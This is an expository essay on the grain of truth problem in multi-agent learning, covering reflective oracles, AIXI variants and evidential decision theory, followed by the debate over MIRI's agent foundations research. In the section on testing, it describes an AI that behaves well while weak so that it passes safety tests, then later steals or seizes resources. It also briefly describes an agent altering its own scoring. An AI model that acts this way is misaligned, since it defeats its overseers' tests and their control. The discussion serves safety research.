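Players who cannot read each other's code must learn from experience how the others behave. AIXI learns this way too, but its prior covers only computable environments, and AIXI itself is uncomputable. When two AIXIs interact, each faces an environment that contains an uncomputable agent, so the true environment is not among its hypotheses. AIXI is then no longer guaranteed to learn to predict the results of its own policy.

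Weaker agents have the same difficulty. Hutter's first bounded agent considers only environments that run for at most t steps per cycle. It needs far more than t steps itself, so it cannot consider an environment that contains a copy of itself. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) note in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* that a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than the environments it learns about. Two agents that learn about each other cannot both meet this requirement.

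### Kalai and Lehrer's theorem

Economists had already studied this problem in repeated games. In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer analysed players who repeat the same game forever. Each player knows its own payoffs and sees every move, but does not know the others' strategies. Each player starts with a prior over those strategies, updates it by Bayes' rule, and maximises its expected discounted payoff.

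The theorem requires each player's prior to give positive probability, however small, to the strategies that its opponents actually use, a condition called the grain of truth. Under this condition, for every ε above zero, the players will with probability 1 eventually behave almost exactly as they would in some ε-Nash equilibrium of the repeated game, in which nobody could gain more than ε by changing strategy alone.

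The grain of truth matters because Bayes' rule can increase a small probability but leaves a probability of zero at zero. Suppose a player gives the opponent's true strategy an initial weight of 0.001, and every alternative assigns each move the opponent makes half the probability that the true strategy assigns it. The true strategy's weight then rises to about 0.5 after ten rounds and 0.999 after twenty. Once each player predicts the others accurately, the best response to its beliefs is also close to a best response to what they actually do.

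The standard example is a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with a small family of strategies. Each strategy cooperates until some fixed round, or until the opponent defects, and then defects forever. One member has no fixed round and defects only after the opponent does. A player who is sure that the opponent will start to defect in round 10 does best to defect from round 9, and this strategy is also in the family. For any prior a player has over the family, some best response is also in the family. Two such players have a grain of truth, and they end up either cooperating forever or defecting forever.

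### Why larger classes fail

This no longer holds if tit for tat is added to the family. Suppose a player defected first because it expected the opponent to do so, and now thinks there is a 20% chance that the opponent is using tit for tat. With the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the player could cooperate for two rounds to see whether the opponent responds. Compared with defecting forever, this loses 1.9 if the opponent's strategy is from the original family. If the opponent uses tit for tat, cooperation resumes and the player gains 17. The expected gain is 0.2 × 17 − 0.8 × 1.9 = 1.88, so the attempt is worthwhile. But no strategy in the enlarged family defects first and then offers to cooperate.

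One could add this strategy as well, but *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains why each such addition tends to require another. If player 2 learns that player 1 might use a new strategy, player 2's beliefs and best response change. Player 1's hypotheses may not include that response, and adding it changes player 1's best response in turn. A solution needs a class that already contains the best responses to beliefs about the class itself.

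Trivial classes of this kind are easy to find. A class that contains only the strategies of one Nash equilibrium qualifies, but its players have nothing to learn. The class of all possible strategies contains every best response, but it is uncountable, so no prior can give each member a positive weight. The class of all computable strategies is countable, but the best response to a universal prior over it is generally uncomputable, as with AIXI. The problem of finding a large class that meets the condition became known as the grain of truth problem, and Hutter included it in his 2009 list of open problems.

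### Reflective oracles

The solution came from a new kind of oracle, which Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, defined at MIRI and the University of California, Berkeley. Their oracle O receives a program M and a fraction p. M may flip coins, and it may also consult O. For any M that is certain to stop and output 0 or 1, O follows these rules:

- If M outputs 1 with a probability greater than p, O answers yes.
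- If M outputs 1 with a probability less than p, O answers no.
- If the probability is exactly p, O may give either answer or choose at random.

Each answer is statistically independent of the others, even when a program repeats a question.

This definition can be satisfied even for a program that queries the oracle about its own output and then does the opposite. Let M be a program that queries O on whether M outputs 1 with a probability greater than 0.5, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. O would be wrong if it always gave the same answer, because M would always output 0 after a yes and 1 after a no. But if O answers yes half the time, M outputs 1 with a probability of exactly 0.5, and the rules allow O to answer at random in that case. No other probability is consistent, so every reflective oracle must answer yes to this query with a probability of 0.5.

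An extended definition covers programs that may run forever. Suppose M outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise never stops. O must answer yes for every p below 0.3 and no for every p above 0.5. In the original construction, O also has a single cutoff between these values, say 0.4, and answers as if M output 1 with probability 0.4 and 0 with probability 0.6. The oracle divides the missing 0.2 between the two outputs, which removes the gap that Solomonoff's prior leaves for programs that stop producing output.

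### Why a reflective oracle exists

Fallenstein and colleagues use a fixed-point theorem to prove that some oracle satisfies these rules for all programs at once. Any assignment of probabilities to the oracle's answers determines how the programs behave, and their behaviour determines which answers would be correct. A reflective oracle is an assignment that is still correct given the behaviour it produces.

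For the reversing program, let x be the probability that O answers yes. If x is below 0.5, the program outputs 1 more than half the time, so the corrected value is 1. If x is above 0.5, the corrected value is 0. If x is exactly 0.5, any value from 0 to 1 is acceptable. A graph of the corrected value against x therefore stays at 1, drops vertically at x = 0.5, and then stays at 0. The vertical part crosses the diagonal, where the corrected value equals x. If the rules required a definite answer in a tie, the graph would have a gap at 0.5 and would not meet the diagonal.

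A theorem by Shizuo Kakutani, which Ky Fan extended to infinitely many dimensions, shows that such a crossing exists for all questions together. It applies when every assignment has at least one acceptable correction, any mixture of acceptable corrections is also acceptable, and the graph has no gaps of this kind. The proof shows that a reflective oracle exists but gives no method for finding one.

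### How Nash equilibria emerge

An agent can use the oracle to choose the better of two actions, 0 and 1. Let u(0) and u(1) be their expected utilities, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The agent considers a program E that outputs 1 with probability

(u(1) − u(0) + 1) / 2.

This probability is greater than one half exactly when action 1 has the higher expected utility. The agent therefore asks the oracle whether E outputs 1 with probability greater than one half, and takes action 1 if the answer is yes. If the two actions are tied, either is optimal.

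To estimate the utilities, E runs a program for the whole world with the agent's action fixed. That world may contain other agents of the same kind. Running them does not start an endless chain of simulations, because each agent only makes a query to the oracle and then acts. The world program does not have to single out the agents, whereas ordinary game theory begins with a list of players.

In matching pennies, suppose Row wins 1 if the coins match and Column wins 1 if they differ. Let r and c be the probabilities that Row and Column show heads. If action 1 is to show heads, Row's program E outputs 1 with probability c and Column's outputs 1 with probability 1 − r. If c is above one half, Row always shows heads. Column then always shows tails, so c is 0, which is a contradiction. Any other case where r or c differs from one half leads to a similar contradiction. Both players must therefore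 show heads exactly half the time, which is the game's only Nash equilibrium. The randomness comes from the oracle, since neither program flips a coin to choose its move.

Fallenstein and colleagues prove that the agents' choices form a Nash equilibrium if and only if the oracle answers their questions reflectively. The agents evaluate an action by what it causes and treat the other players' choices as fixed, so they defect in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

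### Agents that have to learn the game

These agents know the world program, including the programs of the other agents. Leike and colleagues instead use the oracle for agents that must learn about the game and its players. They fix one reflective oracle and consider all environments that a program with access to it can compute. This class includes every ordinary computable environment.

The class solves the grain of truth problem for two reasons. First, it contains a universal mixture of all its environments, since the oracle fills any gaps in the mixture's probabilities. Second, for every environment in the class, a program with access to the oracle can carry out an optimal policy, because the oracle can break ties between equally good actions at random. A Bayes-optimal agent with a universal prior over the class is therefore simple enough to be part of environments in the class, so several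 such agents can each include the others among their hypotheses.

The agents may play badly even though each has a grain of truth. Leike and colleagues give an example with two Bayes-optimal agents that do not know they are playing matching pennies, or even that another player exists. Agent 1, which wins when the coins match, repeats the sequence heads, heads, tails. Agent 2 always shows heads. Each has a dogmatic prior, which gives high probability to getting a reward of 0 forever if it departs from its current policy. Agent 1 wins two thirds of the rounds and agent 2 wins one third, so each expects more from keeping its policy than from changing it. Agent 2 never tries to learn agent 1's sequence, though doing so would let it win every round.

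Kalai and Lehrer's theorem excludes this outcome because their players know the game. An agent that knows it is playing matching pennies also knows that flipping a coin wins half the rounds on average against any opponent, so it would not accept winning only a third of them.

When the game is unknown, the agents need to explore. The main theorem of Leike and colleagues is that if every agent in a game has an expected gap from the best attainable value that goes to zero in every environment of the class, then for every ε above zero, the probability that each agent's policy is within ε of a best response approaches 1. Agents that use Thompson sampling, which at intervals draws a hypothesis at random and adopts the best policy for it, meet this condition.

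In the proof, the game and the other agents together form a single environment from one agent's point of view. This environment belongs to the class, so the guarantee for a single agent applies to each of them. For example, if an agent's expected gap has fallen to 0.0001, the probability that the gap is 0.01 or more is at most 1%.

The theorem covers any number of players and any computable game, whether competitive, cooperative or mixed, and the game does not have to repeat. But the agents learn only about situations they encounter and may respond badly in others, so the result is weaker than an equilibrium in which every player would respond well to any deviation.

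### How computable the construction is

Leike and colleagues also replaced the original existence proof with a procedure. At stage k, the procedure takes the first k questions from a list of all possible questions and restricts the answer probabilities to multiples of 2^−k. It runs the programs in those questions for k steps and searches for a set of answers consistent with the results. At the next stage, it refines these answers and adds another question. If no refinement is consistent, it goes back and tries another set.

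Each stage has only finitely many sets of answers, so the program changes its choice for a given stage only finitely often. In the limit, its answers form a reflective oracle. The oracle is therefore limit-computable, and so are the agents that use it. They improve on exact AIXI in this respect because they can break ties at random and their environments always produce a percept.

The procedure does not indicate when an answer has settled. It is also impractical even at early stages, since stage 10 has 1025^10 (about 10^30) possible sets of answers. Not every reflective oracle is limit-computable, so the result depends on choosing a suitable one.

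### Purely Bayesian players

The 2016 paper stated that its class also satisfied the conditions of Kalai and Lehrer's theorem. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues point out that it neither proved this nor constructed the class of strategies the proof needs. The 2016 paper also wrongly required all players to know that the others are Bayesian. Leike and Taylor co-wrote both papers.

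The new paper constructs a limit-computable class of strategies that contains every computable strategy, as well as a mixture that gives each member of the class positive weight. If all players in a known repeated game use this mixture as their prior for each opponent and respond optimally, they satisfy Kalai and Lehrer's conditions and converge to near-equilibrium behaviour, without any exploration beyond what maximises expected reward. In matching pennies, players who care mainly about the next round end up showing heads about half the time.

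This seems to conflict with earlier impossibility theorems. John Nachbar proved that, in games like matching pennies, no class of strategies can have all of these features:

- Players learn to predict one another.
- The class remains the same under simple changes, such as swapping the names of the moves.
- Every player has a nearly best response in the class.
- For every strategy that randomises, the class has a deterministic counterpart that makes only moves to which the randomising strategy gives at least some fixed probability.

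Wyeth and colleagues avoid the contradiction because their class lacks such deterministic counterparts. To show this, they number all programs and define a strategy that, in round t, queries the oracle for program t's move and makes the opposite one. Any deterministic strategy in the class is one of the numbered programs, so in some round it makes a move that the reversing strategy never makes in that round.

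Dean Foster and Peyton Young proved another impossibility theorem. A rational player randomises only if its options have exactly equal expected value. If the payoffs in matching pennies are changed by small random amounts, exact ties almost never occur, so the players stop randomising. A player who can predict a deterministic opponent would exploit it, so the two players cannot both be rational and also predict each other.

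Wyeth and colleagues reply that their countable class excludes changes by arbitrary real numbers. The oracle can also adjust how it completes programs that never stop, which shifts the players' beliefs enough to make two actions exactly equal. This reply removes the logical conflict, but the convergence of purely Bayesian players in such games then depends on ties that the oracle creates. A program that only approximates the oracle might not reproduce those ties.

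For unknown games, the paper still uses Thompson sampling but requires the prior's weights to add up to exactly 1 and be computable to any precision with the oracle. If the weights add up to less than 1, as those of a universal prior often do, the agent sometimes fails to draw any environment, which leaves its behaviour undefined.

### Agents that predict their own actions

AIXI assumes that it will choose the best action in every future cycle. Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023, instead predicts its future actions and chooses only its present one. This prediction, learned from the agent's own past behaviour, replaces the search through possible plans. In the two-button example from the background section, left pays 0.5 on average, while right pays nothing but makes left pay 3 in the next cycle. Suppose two cycles remain and Self-AIXI expects to press left in the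 last one with probability q, whatever it does now. Pressing right is then worth 3q and pressing left is worth 0.5 + 0.5q, so it presses right if q is above 0.2.

Catt and colleagues assumed that the hypotheses about the agent's behaviour include its real policy, but they did not construct a class of hypotheses for which this is true. Wyeth and colleagues constructed one using a reflective oracle. Whether Self-AIXI always comes to act like AIXI remains open, because the argument also depends on a technical condition on actions the agent does not take, and nobody has shown that any class meets it.

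*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* applies self-prediction to games. Its agents have beliefs about whole universes that include themselves, so an agent's own action can be evidence about what similar agents will do. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, if an agent believes that the other player will match its move with probability s, whichever move it makes, its expected payoff is 3s for cooperating and 5 − 4s for defecting.

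| Probability of the same move (s) | Expected payoff for cooperating | Expected payoff for defecting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| 0.7 | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| 0.8 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 3.0 | 1.0 |

The agent cooperates if s is above 5/7, or about 0.71. Against an exact copy, s is 1, so the agent cooperates. Philosophers call this way of choosing evidential decision theory, because the agent picks the action that would be the best news about the world. Under causal decision theory, an agent considers only what its action causes, so it defects even against a copy. Unlike FairBot, evidential agents do not need access to each other's code.

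The paper derives the belief in similarity from the universal prior. If an agent's program takes 1,000 bits to describe, describing two copies takes only a few more bits. Describing two unrelated programs of that length takes about 2,000 bits, so the prior gives far less weight to any one universe that contains such a pair.

The paper proves four main results:

- With a universal prior, an agent's policy always carries some information about its environment, and vice versa.
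- Agents with a grain of truth converge to an approximate subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent responds almost optimally to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its actions relate to those of others.
- Under additional conditions, they converge towards an embedded equilibrium, which uses the true similarities between agents instead of their beliefs.
- A predictor called the Reflective Universal Inductor exists. It can reason consistently about universes whose agents use the same predictor, and provides an alternative to reflective oracles.

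These theorems do not guarantee cooperation. One agent's policy may carry some information about another, but far too little to raise s above 5/7. A subjective equilibrium can also depend on false beliefs about actions that nobody takes. Two copies that always defect never observe what would happen if they cooperated, so each may keep believing that the other would exploit it. The claim that evidential reasoning is the right standard of rationality for such agents is philosophical, and causal decision theorists reject it.

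### Which equilibrium, and how soon?

Many games have more than one equilibrium, and convergence theorems do not determine which one the players reach. Suppose two drivers each choose a side of the road and get 1 if they choose the same side and 0 otherwise. They are in equilibrium if both keep left, if both keep right, or if each chooses at random, in which case they collide half the time. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that for every Nash equilibrium of such a game, some reflective oracle makes their agents play it, so the choice of oracle determines which equilibrium the drivers reach.

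All the players must also use the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues find this assumption hard to justify for people in general. They suggest, more speculatively, that it might hold for members of a common culture or the parts of a single mind. An agent that predicts only itself and its environment can more reasonably use one oracle for both.

Learning does not remove the problem. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that Kalai and Lehrer used to illustrate their theorem, the players' priors determine whether they cooperate forever or end up defecting forever, and both outcomes satisfy the theorem.

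None of these theorems gives a time by which the agents will be close to equilibrium. The total error of Bayesian prediction is at most proportional to the logarithm of 1/w, where w is the prior weight of the true environment. For a weight of 2^−1000, the bound is proportional to 1,000. But the errors may occur at any time, and the bound covers only predictions about the results of actions the agent takes, so it does not limit how long an agent may overlook a better strategy. Computing the agents' choices adds another delay of unknown length, because no program can determine when its approximation of the oracle has become accurate.

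The theorem for unknown games also has the same weakness as asymptotic optimality in environments with traps. If an exploring agent presses a button that gives every player a reward of 0 forever, every policy is a best response, so the players are in a Nash equilibrium.

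## The dispute over practical relevance

Nobody can run AIXI or build a reflective oracle. The researchers who studied them knew this but expected the theory to help people build safe systems. Other AI researchers doubted that it would, and so did some of the people asked to fund the work.

The dispute centred on MIRI, which had made such theory its main research programme. In Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, asked whether work on MIRI's technical problems was likely to be useful, either to a future team building safe AI or as a public good. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, disputed that AI researchers generally saw reflection (a system's reasoning about itself) as an important problem.

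In March 2015, MIRI's *Introducing Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum* announced a website for research on making machines pursue the goals their developers intend. People came to call this research agent foundations. *What are some substantial critiques of the agent foundations research agenda?* describes it as developing concepts and theoretical solutions for idealised problems.

### The argument from unlimited computation

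Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director from 2015, defended the programme at length. Soares (2015), in *MIRI's Approach*, chose research problems by asking what we would still be unable to solve if the challenge were far simpler, for example if we had enormous computing power and a very simple goal. From these he kept the problems that mathematicians could work on at once, that ordinary AI research would probably not solve, and that people could not safely leave to a machine. His argument has three premises:

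1. Designers who do not understand why a powerful system works cannot establish that it is safe by testing alone.
2. If we could not write a program for a task even with unlimited computing power, we do not yet understand the task.
3. Solving a problem in principle produces concepts that help people build and check practical systems.

Soares illustrates the second premise with an imaginary computer the size of Jupiter that controls robotic factories. Its owner wants as much diamond as possible, defined as carbon atoms each bonded to four others. AIXI's method does not provide a program for this because it treats every hypothesis as a black box that outputs percepts. That is enough to find the plan with the highest reward signal, but a program that maximises diamond has to look inside its hypotheses and count the carbon atoms. It also has to recognise them after it learns that atoms consist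 of smaller particles. Hibbard's model-based utility functions face the same obstacle.

Other tasks pass this test. Suppose an indestructible box displays pictures with questions about them and scores the answers. A bounded version of AIXI, though perhaps impractical, would learn to answer well. If the agent can break the box open, its best plan is probably to alter the scoring, as with the delusion box. Soares concludes that we understand reinforcement learning in principle, but not how to make an agent pursue a goal in the world.

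His example for the third premise is chess. In 1836, Edgar Allan Poe argued that a famous chess-playing automaton was a hoax. He was right, but one of his reasons was that no machine could play chess, because each step of a calculation follows necessarily from the one before and chess moves do not. In 1950, Claude Shannon described how a computer could play perfectly by searching the tree of possible games. No computer can finish that search, and decades passed before IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion. But Deep Blue also searched a game tree, and someone with only Poe's concepts would not have known how to start building such a machine.

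Soares also reports that DeepMind's founders counted the completion of Legg's thesis among four signs that the time was right to start work on general AI.

### Testing and understanding

Soares supports his first premise with an experiment from 2002, in which Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary search to design an oscillating circuit. One design used the tracks on the circuit board as a radio aerial and amplified a signal from a nearby computer, instead of using capacitors as an engineer would have. Tests on a simulated board would have missed this unless the programmers had thought to simulate radio reception.

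In the comments on *MIRI's Approach*, Jacob Cannell proposed testing safety long before any system becomes superintelligent. Developers could start with a hundred childlike AIs, keep the safest designs and repeat the process as the systems improved. They could run the tests in simulated worlds whose inhabitants did not know they had creators.

Other commenters answered that a capable system which depends on people has a reason to behave well whatever its goals are. An unsafe design that passes each test with probability one half will pass ten independent tests only about one time in a thousand. But if it behaves well whenever it is weak, it will always pass all ten, and the tests will provide no evidence against it. A stronger system also has more options. A weak stamp-collecting AI can only buy stamps, while a stronger one might steal money or take over a printing press, so its behaviour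 while weak does not show how it would choose among these.

Cannell replied that developers control what a simulated AI knows, and could give it a range of actions wide enough to cover its later use. His critics doubted that a simulation could be realistic enough for a system meant to do research or disrupt an economy. Cannell granted that theory would be useful if it could lead practice, since there might be little time for experiments.

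The objections to relying on tests are good reasons to seek understanding in general, but they do not show that idealised agents are the right thing to understand. MIRI needed its other two premises to support that claim.

### What unlimited computation leaves out

The most common objection to the second premise is that intelligence is mostly a matter of coping with limited resources. In *New forum for MIRI research* (2015), a critic argued that AIXI had shown that "all the complexity of AGI lies in the practicalities", since the uncomputable theory is so simple. He thought time spent on AIXI-like constructions was probably wasted. A MIRI researcher replied that an equally simple theory of safe AI with unlimited computing power would be very welcome, but nobody had one.

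Cannell suggested that more computing power might make the problem harder. An agent that predicts the far future in full detail must evaluate a huge variety of possible worlds, and people may be unable to define what they want in all of them. Children develop their picture of the world and their values together, starting with small versions of both. Soares replied that an agent can always leave extra computing power unused.

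Kaj Sotala then argued that the assumption can still lead researchers to the wrong question. AIXI can derive everything from one detailed model of the world, so its designer worries about what happens to the concept "carbon atom" when that model changes. An agent with limited resources needs to switch between several models, and its designer has to keep them connected so that the agent's goal means the same thing in each. Sotala expected ordinary AI researchers to solve this problem because any general system would need a solution.

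Cryptography is a clear case where assuming unlimited computation removes the problem, because the assumption makes the attacker's task easier as well as the designer's. A researcher who gave everyone the unlimited computing power that AIXI has would find that anyone could break RSA, and would never arrive at the theory of public-key encryption.

The second premise is still a sound test for missing knowledge when no such opponent is involved. A program that makes diamonds on a small computer would also do so on a large one, so if we cannot write one for the large computer, we cannot write one for the small computer either. But being able to write a program for a large computer does not mean we can write one for a small computer. AIXI, for example, solves reinforcement learning in principle but leaves almost all of the practical work undone.

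In another exchange, a MIRI researcher narrowed the assumption of unlimited computing power, saying that the unlimited algorithm should be the limit of algorithms a real computer could run. With enough computing power, a real computer could then approximate it as closely as desired. It is doubtful that exact AIXI meets this standard, but Leike and Hutter's near-optimal version does, and so do the limit-computable reflective oracles. The restriction avoids some paradoxes but still leaves out problems that exist only because computation is scarce.

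### Does theory come first?

Whether solutions in principle help in practice is partly a historical question. The MIRI researcher on the forum pointed to Turing, who worked out the basics of computer science before general-purpose computers existed. The critic answered that Charles Babbage had designed a general-purpose computer about a century earlier, and that companies had long sold special-purpose calculating machines. Another participant added that Konrad Zuse built an early working computer for practical reasons, perhaps without knowing of Turing's work. On this reading, theorists mostly explain and improve what engineers have already found.

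Soares himself gave a better example against Cannell. In the 1970s, expert systems drew conclusions from databases of facts using large collections of improvised rules. Their builders could have said that the world is too messy for anything else. Judea Pearl and others then developed graphical models, which represent probabilities as a network of causes and effects. These models replaced a whole class of improvised methods. Cannell replied that they did so in only a few fields, such as medical diagnosis, while complicated expert systems continued to dominate robotics, vision and speech recognition for decades. Neural networks eventually displaced most of those systems.

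Both accounts can be true. Pearl worked on a problem that engineers already had, so he could compare his method with the ones they used. Agent foundations researchers chose problems that they expected future engineers to have, so they had no existing methods to compare theirs with.

The forum critic wanted MIRI to work on present systems for this reason. Recommendation engines were showing whisky advertisements to alcoholics, and a method that kept even a simple engine within its creators' values would help people immediately. Such a method would also be more likely to be relevant to the larger problem than a question chosen without any practical test. The researcher agreed that small-scale work like this would be welcome on the forum, but warned that methods that work for weak systems may fail when a much stronger system faces decisions unlike any in its training.

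They also disagreed about when general AI would arrive. The critic, writing in 2015, expected it between 2025 and 2030 and argued that a theory-first approach is useless until the theory is nearly complete. The researcher considered that timeline fairly unlikely. Another commenter's median estimate was around 2070.

### Systems that no simple theory describes

The same critic expected the first superintelligent systems to be a "hodge-podge" of special techniques, which is also how he saw the human mind. If so, a proof about an agent based on a single elegant principle might not apply to them.

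The researcher's answer relied on the common programming practice of separating interface from implementation. A technique that works meets some standard, such as predicting well on new data. One could design a safe agent around Solomonoff induction and then ask whether a practical method such as deep learning predicts well enough to replace it. The design would depend on the standard and not on how the method meets it.

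This works only if the standard captures everything that matters for safety, and a standard for prediction may not. The dogmatic prior meets the same long-run standard for prediction as an ordinary universal prior, yet an agent that uses it behaves completely differently. A specification for a component of an agent must therefore cover what the component predicts about actions the agent has not taken, which is hard to check from past performance.

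Richard Ngo raised a deeper doubt in *Realism about rationality* (2018). He asked whether intelligence is more like momentum or more like evolutionary fitness. Momentum has a simple, exact definition that applies to every object. Fitness is also a real and useful concept, but it depends on so many details of an organism and its surroundings that no short formula can calculate it. Ngo called the view that intelligence resembles momentum "realism about rationality". He thought this view makes several ideas seem natural, including an ideal decision theory and an objectively correct degree of belief for a reasoner with limited computing power. If intelligence is more like fitness, the search for such ideals may never produce anything that applies to real minds.

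Population genetics suggests a reply to Ngo's objection. If half of a population carries a gene and its carriers leave 10% more offspring, the gene's share rises to 1.1/2.1, or about 52%, in the next generation. Biologists can use this exact rule even though they cannot calculate the 10% from the animal's anatomy. A theory of rational agents might likewise connect beliefs, goals and actions without predicting which beliefs a trained system will have. But safety often depends on what those beliefs are, so the objection still limits how much one can expect from the theory.

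Ngo later became more optimistic about general principles. In *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, he argues that agents of every size, from single minds to whole societies, follow the same principles, so what social scientists learn can help technical researchers with alignment. His hope differs from MIRI's because it draws on the study of existing agents.

### Open Philanthropy's reviews

Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, investigated MIRI in 2016. Seven computer science professors, a graduate student and Open Philanthropy's technical advisors reviewed five of MIRI's papers. The funder concluded that the research had little potential to reduce risks from advanced AI compared with other technical work. It called this conclusion especially tentative, and some advisors thought that versions of the programme could have significant value if MIRI pursued them well. Open Philanthropy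 gave MIRI $500,000 that year.

Soares, writing as So8res in *All of So8res's Comments + Replies*, recalls that MIRI had first sent reviewers what it considered its four most important results of 2015. One showed that a certain class of theorem provers could reason about themselves without paradox. Some reviewers found the paper on this result novel and impressive, so they did not simply dismiss an unfamiliar style of work.

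Daniel Dewey, who had proposed value learning in 2011, led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety by 2017. That year he published his own assessment of what MIRI called highly reliable agent design, which covered logical uncertainty, decision theory, agents that reason about more powerful successors, and induction by agents that are part of the world. He and his colleagues had spent more than a hundred hours trying to write down detailed arguments for the work, but found most of them neither persuasive nor faithful to MIRI's views. He settled on the simple argument that without a satisfying account of how a system should reason, designers will make many mistakes, and even small mistakes in a very powerful system could be catastrophic.

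Dewey agreed that AIXI, Solomonoff induction and causal decision theory are unsatisfactory accounts of how an AI should reason, and that some plausible design mistakes would be catastrophic. He also agreed that people should be very worried about an advanced system if they have no description of its workings that makes them confident in it, but he doubted that MIRI's research would provide such a description.

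| Claim | Dewey's credence |
|---|---|
| The theory will apply to advanced AI systems | about 25% |
| If it matured and researchers did relatively little other alignment work, it would significantly help them build aligned AI | about 20% |
| Other research, especially learning to reason from humans, looks more promising | about 75% |
| The theory will be very helpful, allowing for that other research | about 10% |

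He put question marks after the 25% and the 75%, and based his funding advice on the 10%. He gave three main reasons for these figures.

He had found no case in which researchers used a complete set of axioms for an AI system to predict, explain or fix a problem in that system. AIXI was the closest example, and it did not seem to have helped with real systems, although two accomplished machine-learning researchers had told him that AIXI inspired their work. Practical approximations might also lose the properties that made the axioms attractive. Researchers may be able to describe a neural network as an approximation of Solomonoff induction and still learn nothing about how it fails.

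Few AI researchers supported the programme, although several had taken up other topics that MIRI promoted, such as how to specify human values and how to keep a system open to correction. Dewey considered whether MIRI's distance from academia explained the lack of support. He believed it explained why philosophers had neglected MIRI's decision theory, which he regarded as a significant advance. But he thought it was a less likely explanation for the AI researchers, because the reviews he had seen were accurate and thoughtful.

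Dewey also preferred an alternative based largely on the work of Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of reflective oracles. Developers would train a system to reason in ways that match human examples or earn human approval, and to consult people when it is unsure. Even a vague understanding of people would let the system predict that they do not want to be killed or manipulated, and it could correct its remaining errors by asking. If ignorance of basic theory did cause failures, he expected some of them to appear early, in systems too weak to do great harm.

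Dewey conceded that his case for the alternative was loose, since little work had been done on it. Learned reasoning might be much harder to align than formally specified reasoning, and parts of MIRI's theory, such as logical uncertainty, might prove necessary after all. He respected MIRI's researchers and thought there was more than a 1% chance that they were closer to the truth than he was. He favoured funding some of their work, at roughly MIRI's existing size, because few others would.

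Soares accepted most of this summary but changed the claim about small mistakes. He thought a seriously flawed design would most likely fail to work, or be misaligned in a way its developers could easily see. He saw the danger in an early choice that made the system very hard to align later. He compared it to the decision in the early 1970s to mark the end of a text string in C with a special character instead of storing its length, which was still causing security flaws decades later.

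He also explained that AIXI had had so little influence because it combined ideas that researchers already used, such as complexity penalties and tree search, and the combination added little for those who knew the parts. He expected a good theory of logical uncertainty to be useful in machine learning in the way that Bayesian justifications are. His explanation of AIXI's limited influence is plausible, but it weakens AIXI as a precedent. If the most complete theory of an ideal agent added little to what engineers knew, the case for the practical value of such theories depends on whether the missing pieces, such as logical uncertainty, would add more.

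*Logical Induction* helped change Open Philanthropy's mind. In late 2017, the funder awarded MIRI $3.75 million over three years, partly because an outstanding machine-learning researcher had reviewed the paper very positively. The review was evidence that the research was good, but not that it would lead to safer systems.

### Removing confusion

In a strategy update of November 2018, Soares described the aim of MIRI's research as "deconfusion", which means becoming able to think about a subject without constantly talking nonsense. On this view, a critic who asks which component of a future system will contain a reflective oracle has misunderstood the purpose. Soares had given Dewey a similar explanation of MIRI's work on logical uncertainty. He said MIRI studied it because every system that reasons about the physical world has to deal with it, not to prevent one particular accident, and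 that people who understand such reasoning are better placed to prevent many kinds of failure.

It is hard to tell when this defence has succeeded. A proof that resolves an old puzzle might satisfy a commenter who otherwise disagreed with MIRI's critics, but such proofs could accumulate without ever helping anyone build anything. Theoretical computer scientists face the same risk, but engineers regularly use their algorithms and find out whether they work.

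Cole Wyeth, lead author of the 2025 work on reflective oracles, defended AIXI in particular. He first presented his essay as rebutting nearly all criticisms of AIXI, but later called that a drastic overstatement. His revised view is that many criticisms are roughly correct but too informal. Even critics usually accept that AIXI is a good model of superintelligence in a restricted setting. If it fails outside that setting, an exact account of the failure should reveal the obstacle, and he points out that complexity theorists routinely turn their obstacles into results.

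Wyeth also questions which problems people have to solve in advance. Some researchers at MIRI worried that an agent with the wrong decision theory could be exploited by threats. He replies that a superintelligent agent could notice this danger itself and keep its code secret or build a successor that is harder to exploit. His reply depends on the agent already having goals we can trust.

Christiano's argument that the universal prior is "malign" is a good test of Wyeth's approach. Some short programs compute whole universes, and those universes may contain civilisations that want to influence anyone who predicts with the universal prior. Such a civilisation could simulate the predictor's world exactly up to some moment, then change what happens next. The predictor could not use its past observations to tell the simulation from reality.

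Wyeth at first gave this little weight, because being inside a simulation seemed to need a longer description than ordinary physics. A commenter then calculated the lengths. To specify the real world, a program needs the laws of physics, the starting conditions and the location of the predictor. To specify a simulation, it needs the same laws, different starting conditions and the location of the simulation. The simulators arise by themselves as the program runs, so they add no bits. If each location takes 60 bits, the starting conditions are equally simple and the other civilisation runs a trillion simulations, the simulations together have a trillion times the weight of the real world.

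Wyeth now considers the argument plausible, though he thinks it is a needlessly complicated example of how a bad prior can prevent exploration. The exchange supports his claim that exact reasoning about AIXI is productive, since a short calculation changed a committed defender's view, but it did not produce a theorem. The calculation assumes that many civilisations would choose to run such simulations, and nobody has shown that a practical predictor would behave like the universal prior in this respect.

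### Theories that start with limited computers

Cannell associated theory with exact solutions and experiment with approximation. Another commenter, Squark, objected that the distinction between theory and experiment is separate from the one between exact and approximate solutions, because complexity theorists prove a great deal about approximate algorithms. Some later safety research takes this approach and assumes limited computing power from the start.

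Vanessa Kosoy set out her learning-theoretic agenda in 2018, with support from MIRI. She judges an agent by its regret (the reward it loses because it does not know the environment) and looks for guarantees that hold after a definite time, which most results about AIXI and logical induction lack. She also wants algorithms that run in polynomial time.

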